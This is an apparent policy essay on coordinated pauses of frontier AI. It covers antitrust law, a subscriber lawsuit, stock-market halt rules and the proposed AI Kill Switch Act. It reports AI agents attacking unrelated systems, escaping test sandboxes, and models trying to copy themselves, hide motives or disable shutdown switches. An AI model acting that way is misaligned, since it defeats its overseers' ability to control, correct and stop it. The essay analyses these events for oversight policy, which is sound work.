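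Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a group of agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable group could take over computers across the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if developers used them to make models safer.

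Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
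- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, with some way of checking compliance.

He asked the companies to slow down together, not to stop training altogether or switch off any service. Like the designers of market-wide halts, he wanted to remove the competitive penalty for acting alone. He argued that if the companies slowed together, they could do the safety work without giving up their commercial positions.

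Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the heads of three competitors, responded in agreement the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, answered that the companies were free to slow down on their own. Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

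Sacks was right about the law, since a company that slows down without consulting its competitors makes no agreement with them. But his answer does not address the competitive disadvantage of slowing down alone. Anthropic had already said that a pause by one developer alone would mainly change which company was in the lead.

On 26 September Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its agents had again escaped from a sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain them. ChatGPT remained available. These pauses are evidence that a leading company will sometimes interrupt development without waiting for its rivals, at least after a failure in its own systems. They are only weak evidence that it would suspend a service, which would lose customers much sooner.

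Three days later the White House took a different course when Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

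In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei still called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett had thought a similar worry about China was overblown because they expected pauses to be short and export controls to limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. Amodei now wanted Congress to pass a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace development at the frontier.

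### Why an agreement to stop may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law since 1890, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the reasons for them. For example, if the only two bakeries in a town agree to halve their bread production, they cannot defend the agreement by arguing that people were eating too much bread.

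An agreement to limit output is one of those kinds. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as such an agreement, because the developers would be agreeing not to build or release products. The mutual auditor is easier to defend, since each developer has a contract only with the auditor. But one company's failed test would restrict another's output, and a court might disregard the separate contracts.

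Courts might reject a safety justification even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and that a court could not decide otherwise for the engineers' industry.

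Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the harm could be catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who were not their customers. A company's lawyers would still have to warn it of years of litigation. A plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times the loss, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not.

Antitrust law discourages the features that would make a joint pause work. Developers need a firm commitment, a duty to notify one another, a way to check compliance and a penalty for cheating, but each of these is also evidence of an agreement. Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies could instead make separate commitments without discussing them, and let an auditor relay test results. This would lower the legal risk, but it would also remove much of the assurance that competitors will stop too, which is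 the reason for a joint plan.

A joint suspension would resemble an output restriction even more closely than a slowdown does, since paying customers would get no service while it lasted. But a stop of a few hours after a specific fault, with a fixed way of ending it, would be much easier to justify under the rule of reason than an open-ended limit on progress. The companies could not be sure in advance, however, that a court would consider the justification.

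A worldwide pause would raise antitrust questions in other countries too. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and Alaga and Schuett think that even exchanging plans to pause could violate it.

### Four subscribers sue

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and each pays for at least one of the companies' AI services. They want to represent other subscribers nationwide.

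The plaintiffs argue that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, so that subscribers get less for their money. They want triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they build their case from public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

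The plaintiffs say the confirmation came from OpenAI. Amodei had written that the government should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that joint work with two rivals, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision not to wait as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

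They do not accuse the companies of inventing the dangers. If the court followed the engineers' case, it would not need to decide whether the companies' fears were sincere.

The subscribers who sued may find it hardest to prove that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough alone. The subscribers can also point out that Amodei openly invited his rivals to coordinate and that some of them were already talking. But executives can agree that AI is moving too fast without promising one another to slow down, and the talks Lehane described may have been about testing or security. He did not name SpaceXAI among the participants, so the case against that company looks weaker. The subscribers have no internal documents or confidential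 witnesses to fill these gaps.

The plaintiffs would also have to show a loss. That requires an estimate of how good the services would have been without the alleged agreement, and they sued before a slowdown could have had much visible effect. The damages could still be large. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 million subscribers each pay $20 a month and a jury finds that the slowdown made each subscription worth $1 a month less. The loss over a year would be $240 million, and the tripled damages would be $720 million.

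The companies' joint lobbying is probably legal under antitrust law. US courts generally allow competitors to lobby the government together, even for a rule that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs object to a private agreement made before Congress has acted, but say they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that the court in *Buist* had not certified the subscribers as a class by 3 October. The court appears not to have ruled by early December on whether the claims can go ahead. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed an antitrust claim by ChatGPT users against Microsoft. In that claim, the users alleged that Microsoft forced OpenAI to use only its cloud computing, so the decision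 is a poor guide to *Buist*.

### Do the companies need an exemption?

Amodei and Felstead both think that fear of antitrust law could prevent useful cooperation, though neither wants a general exemption. Felstead prefers a statute that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a defined threshold, because companies obeying a legal order are not conspiring. He set out broader proposals in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). In a March 2026 Lawfare article, he also suggested that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, could promise to judge honest safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors.

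Others think the companies already have enough freedom to work together. Altman's reply to Amodei implied as much. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes allow joint safety work, with varying degrees of protection and oversight.

Some critics distrust the request itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed that everyone slow down. A limit on the rate of progress can protect a leader's position even if the leader proposed it in good faith. Alaga and Schuett had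 raised a similar worry.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because "coordination" covers very different things. Existing law probably allows companies to share test methods, warn one another about security flaws and report accidents, provided they don't share prices or product plans. A binding promise to hold back a model or shut down a service is much riskier, and the case for new legal protection there is strong. The waiver Amodei described might not be enough, because permission to hold "safety conversations" would let companies discuss a joint suspension but would not clearly protect them when they carried it out.

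### Why stock exchanges can share a halt rule

A market-wide trading halt looks like the kind of agreement that antitrust law forbids, because competing exchanges all stop trading at the same moment and under the same conditions. They can do this because of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires an exchange to file nearly every rule change with the SEC. Before a rule takes effect, the SEC publishes the proposal, invites comments and approves it only if it is consistent with the Act. As part of that review, the SEC considers whether the rule would burden competition unnecessarily.

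The Securities Exchange Act contains no blanket exemption from antitrust law, and the Supreme Court has decided case by case where antitrust law applies. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, and had refused to tell him why. The Court upheld his antitrust claim. The SEC had no power at the time to review that kind of decision, so without antitrust law nobody would have checked whether the exchange was abusing its position. The Court said that securities law displaced antitrust law only where necessary to make the Act work.

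In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), by contrast, the Court held that the exchange was immune from antitrust law when it fixed the commissions its members charged. The exchange had done this for many years, and in most industries it would be plainly illegal price-fixing. But Congress had given the SEC power over commission rates, and the SEC had used it. The Court reasoned that without immunity, an antitrust judge could have forbidden what the SEC allowed.

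The Court extended this reasoning in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007). Investors had accused large investment banks of conspiring to inflate the prices of newly issued shares. The banks won, although the SEC itself disapproved of much of the alleged conduct. The Court feared that juries around the country would draw the line between lawful and unlawful cooperation in different places, and that banks would then avoid cooperation that the SEC wanted. It considered four things:

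- whether a regulator had legal authority over the conduct;
- whether the regulator had actually used that authority;
- whether applying both sets of laws could produce conflicting demands;
- whether the conduct was central to what securities law regulates.

The halt rule does well on all four. The SEC has authority over exchange rules and has used it repeatedly, from the first halt rule in 1988 to the permanent one in 2022. It scrutinized the exchanges' proposals and held out for regular tests and reviews before making the rule permanent. An antitrust order against the halt would contradict the SEC's approval, and deciding when the market should trade is central to the SEC's work. A trader who sued the exchanges for closing together would almost certainly lose.

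AI developers have no such protection from antitrust law, because no federal agency approves a common rule for them. If they adopted a joint suspension rule now, a court would treat it as a private agreement between competitors.

### Who could approve a rule for AI?

The exchanges write and run the trading-halt rule, and a public body has the power to refuse it. The AI industry already has something like the exchanges' part of this arrangement in the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Alaga and Schuett proposed that the Forum require developers to commit to pausing as a condition of membership. The Forum could also write a suspension rule, but its members are competitors. Without a regulator overseeing it, its rules would have no more immunity from antitrust law than any other agreement among its members.

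The federal antitrust agencies could quickly provide part of the government oversight. The Justice Department can review a proposed arrangement and state whether it intends to sue. A statement that it does not would reassure the companies, but subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue. Neither the Justice Department nor the FTC is set up to judge whether an AI service is safe enough to restart.

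Encouragement from the White House would not protect AI developers from antitrust law either. Oil companies that bought surplus petrol in the 1930s to support its price argued that federal officials had known of and approved the programme. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that informal approval gave them no immunity. The president's signature on the accord of September 2026 would therefore not protect AI developers if they later agreed to stop together.

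The Defense Production Act lets the federal government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for purposes of national defence, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. Companies that follow such an agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. Officials must supervise the agreement, and the attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not achieve the same purpose. In 2020, the government used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. A plan to suspend AI services during a large cyberattack might qualify, though a general slowdown of research would be harder to bring under the Act. Either would also need the administration's support.

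A state could allow developers to suspend services together without federal approval, because the Sherman Act does not reach private conduct that a state clearly authorises and actively supervises. California, where several of the largest developers are based, could in principle approve a common suspension rule and appoint an agency to oversee it. The state would need staff able to check each use of the rule, because courts do not accept nominal supervision. A federal law could still override the scheme.

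Congress could remove most of the doubt about antitrust law. It could write the duty to stop into law, order a shutdown through an agency, or copy the exchanges' arrangement by giving an agency power to approve a rule the developers drafted. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation had largely stalled by late November. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have shown more interest in AI rules, though the White House may resist.

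The agency would need the power to reject the industry's draft plans, demand changes and examine how the companies had used the rule afterwards. Silver's case showed that a regulator's existence does not protect an agreement from antitrust law if the regulator has no power to review it. The agency would also need a way to learn, without relying on the companies, when a service had become dangerous. This is easier for the SEC, because anyone can see how far the S&P 500 has fallen.

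## The AI Kill Switch Act and other proposed powers to stop AI systems

The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would let a federal department order a company to stop its AI service. A company that obeyed would face little antitrust risk. But the order would go only to the company whose system had caused the trouble, so its competitors could keep their services running.

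The government had stopped an AI service a few weeks earlier without any law written for the purpose. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its control over exports to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. The article summarises the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent standard for using it. The episode shows that a stop aimed at some users can spread to all of them if the provider cannot tell them apart.

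Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced their bill on 23 July, the same week OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. They called the export law an awkward way to shut down a dangerous model (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

### Which companies would need a switch

The bill's number is H.R. 9917, and its short title is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The details here come from the text that Lieu published. It covers a company that meets three conditions:

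- It runs an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at the market price of cloud computing, or it runs a product built on such a system.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions within 90 days and then every year. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect the country's computer networks.

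Because the bill includes products built on someone else's model, it could cover a large cloud company that resells a developer's system. That would help because a developer's own switch may not stop the copies that other companies run, a problem that exchanges do not have. But a reseller with $200 million in revenue would not have to build a switch. Neither would a new company whose service became popular in March, however capable its model, because it would have earned too little the year before.

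Each covered company would have to keep the ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated measures for when there is credible evidence that an incident may be coming. The company could slow the model, limit access or computing power, disable one function, or suspend the whole system. It could also move whatever depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version.

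The bill requires the Secretary only to consider the graduated measures, so a Secretary could decide against them and still comply with the law. Only the four basic abilities are compulsory, and the bill does not require companies to practise using them. Exchanges, by contrast, must test their halt messages every year, and preparations for one test uncovered two faults.

### When the government could order a stop

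The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
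- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own trained parameters.

Only the second kind requires any damage, so the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt. The fourth is very broad and, read literally, might include an office agent that deleted a customer's files to finish a task sooner. The main protection against overreaction is that the response must be proportionate to the incident.

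The bill does not count events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses. Because of this exception, it is unclear whether the bill would cover the attack that prompted it. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that a pre-release OpenAI model had escaped its test environment. The company could argue that the whole episode was part of a test. The government could answer that the environment was no longer controlled once the model had left it. The government's reading seems more sensible, but Congress could settle the matter by stating that the exception ends when a system escapes.

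The bill's emergency power fits the June shutdown even less well. According to the sponsors, the Commerce Department acted because Anthropic's models were so good at hacking. Skill alone is not a covered incident, so the Secretary could not have used this power to order the shutdown unless something else had happened. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a supporter, praised the bill for letting the government act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe. In the text, that phrase applies to the measures companies might have to prepare, but an emergency order requires an incident that has already happened.

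Before issuing an order, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to comply "as soon as practicable". It would preserve the model and its activity records, notify users where it could, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The agency would check compliance by audit or inspection, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

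A company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the petition would fail. A company that received an order at noon on Monday and petitioned at noon on Wednesday might not get an answer until the following Monday. A provider with sales of $10 million a day could lose $70 million in that week. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

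A company that disobeyed an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Other violations would carry penalties of up to $2 million a day. The higher figure equals the daily sales of a company with annual sales of $7.3 billion, so a larger company could lose more in sales by stopping than it would pay in fines. In the earlier example of two AI providers, a penalty had to exceed $30 million to make stopping the better choice, so one day's maximum fine would not be enough. But the attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, and few companies would want customers to know they were defying it.

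### How the order differs from a trading halt

| | US market-wide trading halt | Emergency order under H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% | An official finds that a covered incident has occurred |
| Decision on the day | None needed | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials |
| Who stops | All share venues, with options and index futures | "The covered entity at issue" |
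| Speed | Under a second for most shares, about a minute for futures in 2020 | As soon as practicable |
| Size of the stop | The same for everyone | Anything from one account to the whole system |
| Length | 15 minutes or the rest of the day | Not fixed |
| Restart | Reopening auctions | No procedure |
| Practice | At least one industry test a year | None required |
| Review afterwards | Exchanges report to the SEC within six months | Secretary reports to Congress, with no deadline |

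The phrase "the covered entity at issue" makes this a power to halt individual companies. Under US law, a singular term in a statute normally includes the plural, so the Secretary could probably stop several companies if each had an incident. But it would be hard to argue that a competitor whose systems were working normally was "at issue".

One advantage of an official's judgement over an index is that the Secretary could suspend only a few accounts when that was enough, while the S&P 500 trigger stops trading in healthy and troubled companies alike. But nobody can calculate from public data whether the Secretary will act. Customers also couldn't know when the service would return, because the bill sets no time limit and no test the company could pass to have the order lifted. OpenAI was in a similar position in Italy in 2023 until the regulator gave it a written list of demands.

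Selective orders also create an incentive for abuse that a halt rule avoids. If an order sends one company's customers to its rivals, the rivals gain from persuading officials that the incident was serious. Officials could also use the power against a company they disliked for reasons unrelated to the incident. The appeals court might overturn such an order, but probably not before many customers had left.

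### What a clause for stopping together would need

The bill would require every large provider to be able to stop its service, which is necessary for a joint suspension. A joint suspension would also need a power that the bill lacks, to order providers that have had no incident of their own to stop their services at the same time.

Such a clause would need a second test, since a fault in one service is not always a reason to stop the others. If a faulty update makes A's model delete files, customers are safer when they move to B, and stopping B would penalize a company that had avoided the fault. But if criminals are using A's model to hack hospitals and B's model is just as capable, stopping only A sends the criminals to B. Before stopping the other services, the Secretary should therefore have to find that they probably share the danger or that users would carry it to them.

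The clause would also have to define which services stop. It could list every covered company, or only those that offer the dangerous function. If the danger came from agents that run code, all providers could disable that function and still answer ordinary questions. Chinese companies limited disruption in this way when they blocked photographed exam questions. A narrow joint stop also gives ordinary customers less reason to look for a substitute.

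All the companies would need the same starting time and an automatic message that their systems could act on. If the rule were to stop "as soon as practicable", a company that took six hours to comply could spend that time serving the customers of a company that stopped at once. In March 2020, relaying the halts to Chicago by telephone delayed the halt in futures trading by only a minute, but the exchanges had a call open before each halt.

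The restart rules would be the hardest part to write. If company B returns after a day and company A, which has the fault, stays off for a week, A loses customers for the other six days just as if it had stopped alone. If B must wait for A, it loses a week's sales because of A's fault and will probably sue. A reasonable compromise would be a short joint stop, perhaps of 24 hours, that ended automatically unless the Secretary renewed it with written reasons. Companies that shared the fault would stay off until they passed a published test. A would still lose customers after the first day, but everyone would have time to find out whether the danger was confined to A.

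Congress could also choose a milder measure than stopping the rivals, such as letting them keep serving existing customers but barring them from taking new ones while A was off. That would reduce permanent losses while disrupting the public much less. It would do little about the many people who already have accounts with both A and a rival.

### Other proposals in the United States and Britain

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), links to four official proposals: H.R. 9917, a Senate bill (S. 5417), a House bill from Representative Thomas Kean, and an executive order from California.

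S. 5417 is probably the AI Emergency Button Act of Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana. Kennedy wanted anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch. Unlike Lieu and Moran, he would let the companies decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate for unanimous consent, which can pass a bill quickly unless a senator objects. Rand Paul of Kentucky, also a Republican, objected.

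Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The next day Paul told reporters that Congress should hear from people in the industry before regulating something so widespread, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). His objection is a good reason to define the covered systems carefully, but it applies less to H.R. 9917, whose thresholds would exclude most software companies.

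Kennedy had told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections and probably in the weeks after them. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, about Congress: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

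Several senators from both parties, including Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were also drafting a broader safety bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. Gold reported that some people in Washington thought it was the only bill with a chance before 2027. Negotiators wanted to give companies a legal duty to guard against catastrophic risks and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) described the blocking power as a right to seek injunctions, which would leave the decision to a judge. That would be slower than an order from the Secretary but harder to misuse.

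H.R. 9917 was still in committee in mid-September and does not appear to have moved since. None of these bills had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's order on 18 September, two days after Kennedy's attempt. Its stated aims are to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch. A governor's order directs state agencies, so requiring private companies to build a switch would normally take legislation as well. A federal law like the Senate draft could override that legislation.

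The British government rejected calls for a kill switch that same month. The headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, comes from a remark about systems created in the United States. Britain could block its own residents from using an American service, as Italy in effect did with ChatGPT, but it could not switch off the American computers.

### Whether a switch would hold

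Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist whose work helped create modern AI, told CNN in September that a kill switch would not work in the long run. When Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Semafor described the general worry that a model aware that people may switch it off can try to copy itself elsewhere, hide its motives or disable the switch. Researchers have caught models trying all three.

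Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a company that controls the servers can cut their power or disconnect them from the network. "You literally unplug a cable," he said. This stops a model, provided that people know which machines it is running on and someone is willing to disconnect them. Vermeer thought local measures of this kind could be enough for the incidents seen so far, but doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible.

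Hinton and Vermeer may both be right, because they were considering different periods and different systems. A switch outside the model should work on an ordinary service with a serious fault, but it won't stop a copy that has already escaped to unknown computers. It therefore makes sense for H.R. 9917 to count interference with a shutdown, and a model's unauthorised access to its own parameters, as incidents in themselves, because either could be a warning that the switch is about to stop working.

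People may also fail to use a working switch. Vermeer told Hall that companies have poor incentives to shut a system down, because doing so disrupts their operations and puts them at a competitive disadvantage. A law requiring companies to build a switch, such as Kennedy's, does not remove those harms. A government order overcomes a company's reluctance, and ordering companies to stop at the same time would also reduce the harm to each of them.

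### Who should decide

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. H.R. 9917 does better than the June export order because it names the official, defines the incidents and provides for an appeal. But proportionality is its only guide to when an incident is serious enough to justify stopping a service on which millions of people depend, so that threshold is still vague.

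Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that people would have to decide whether to stop a system, possibly before they had all the information. The exchanges solved this problem by deciding in advance when to halt trading. OpenAI has had a similar rule for suspicious agents since the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, when the company's automated monitor raises an alarm, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

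The same default would be harder to defend for an entire service. Mistakenly pausing one agent wastes an afternoon's work, but mistakenly suspending every leading chatbot would disrupt much of the economy. A government could reasonably use the default for small, short measures and require stronger evidence for large ones. The bill's graduated measures would suit this approach if the Secretary made them compulsory.

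### Keeping dependent services running

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) pointed out that a government-ordered shutdown of an AI model could interrupt businesses that rely on it. Paul's example of prescription software shows how serious this could be. If a hospital's software uses an AI model to check for dangerous drug combinations, suspending the model might harm patients.

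The bill would require the company to warn users where practicable and the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. The graduated measures could also include switching to a backup. None of these guarantees that a hospital will have a working substitute. A provider can keep an older model ready, but it can't make customers test their software with it. Many developers were late to replace a retired model even when they had months of notice.

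A firmer backup duty would therefore have to apply to both providers and customers. Providers could keep an earlier version running for essential customers, who could practise switching to it once a year. If the danger is a new ability, such as finding flaws in other companies' software, a version that predates it may be safe enough. But if all versions share the faulty component, a customer such as a hospital will need different software or a procedure its staff can carry out by hand.

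When one AI provider stops, a rival's service is the obvious backup, but a joint suspension removes that backup when everyone needs it. A clause requiring simultaneous suspension would therefore need either a short list of exempt uses or a rule that older and weaker models stay available throughout. Exemptions would weaken the stop, because other customers would try to qualify for them. Keeping weaker models running seems better, since it would also give ordinary users an alternative to leaving.

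### Where a stop can take effect

Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by the level at which they act, from the hardware up to the software through which AI systems do things online. Different organisations control these levels, and the developer may not be one of them. The table combines some of Feldgoise and colleagues' examples with measures from the bill, the Axios article and Hall's article.

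| Level | Who could act | Narrow stop | Broad stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's credentials | The business using the agent | One request or session | A whole company account |
| AI service | The developer or a cloud company | One user | All inference |
| Network | A network operator | One internet address | Connections among many addresses |
| Data centre | The operator of the site | One chip | The whole site |
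| Licensed chips | The body that issues the licences | One chip's permission to run | Permission for all such chips |

Salesforce already sells a product that works at the first level by blocking the credentials an agent needs for its task. The last level is mostly a proposal. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested building advanced chips that would run only with a valid licence. Nitzberg described a version in which each chip stops unless it receives a fresh message every minute.

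That design reverses the exchanges' arrangement, in which trading continues until a halt message arrives and a lost message lets a venue trade for too long. With Nitzberg's chips, a lost message would stop computers that were working properly, and an attacker could shut down a country's data centres by blocking the messages. The licensing body would need backup channels at least as reliable as the exchanges'.

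The right level depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues write that a provider could stop a criminal customer by blocking an address or restricting access to the model. If an agent had escaped without its operator noticing, officials might need several broader measures at once, carried out by organisations that do not normally work together. They would have to work out where the incident came from, which measure would do the least damage, whom to call, and how to check that the stop had worked.

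H.R. 9917 applies mainly to AI services. It gives the Secretary no general power over network operators or data centres, unless they also sell covered AI systems. This is enough to suspend the main commercial services, because their providers control the software that answers requests. It would not be enough to stop a copy of an AI system running on a stolen account at another company.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examine a much wider stop in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They ask what governments would need for a coordinated halt to dangerous AI development and deployment. Governments would have to know where advanced chips are, monitor what those chips are doing, control the production of new ones, and keep trained models from spreading. These requirements build on one another, because a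 regulator cannot inspect a computer it does not know about, and a list of today's chips is of little use if someone can build more in secret.

Most of this would be unnecessary for a 24-hour suspension of a few known services. It becomes necessary when the suspension must last longer or must reach people who refuse to take part. A joint suspension without most of this therefore works only if the services outside it are too weak, too small or too inconvenient to matter.

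### Open-weight models and foreign services

Lieu told CNBC that his bill, as written, would not affect open-weight models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The makers of these models cannot switch off downloaded copies. Lieu left open the possibility of adding such models to an alert system later.

His description is slightly too broad. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers still controls its own copy, and the bill's definitions appear to cover that service if the model cost enough to develop and the company earned enough from it. Most people who use the largest open-weight models rent access from a host, because the models need expensive servers. A business with its own servers could keep using them, and so could a customer of a host below the $500 million threshold.

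The bill does not exclude foreign providers, and a Chinese company with enough revenue could meet its definitions, but enforcement would be difficult. The Secretary could not send inspectors to disconnect servers in Shanghai, and a fine is hard to collect from a company with no property in the United States. The government could try to block American access to the service, but some Americans would get around the block with VPNs, as Italians did, and it would not affect users in other countries.

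These substitutes are already good. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A customer cut off from every leading closed service that day could have moved to a model roughly as good as the leaders had been in early September, and would have lost little for most office work.

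Stock exchanges left overnight trading outside their halt rule when it was under 1% of volume. The share of AI use outside a suspension would probably be larger and would grow once the leading services stopped and their customers switched to services still running, especially if those customers had prepared for it. A longer suspension would give more of them time to switch.

How much this matters depends on why the services stopped. If the leading models share a fault that the open ones lack, customers who switch to open-weight models avoid the danger, and only the competitive penalty remains. If the problem is an ability that criminals can use, they may find much of it in an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. The average gap of three months does not show whether that ability has spread, because an open-weight model can be close behind in programming and further behind in hacking.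 But if the gap stays about the same, suspending the closed services over such an ability would gain a few months at most, which defenders could use to repair the threatened systems.

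## What could trigger an automatic AI suspension

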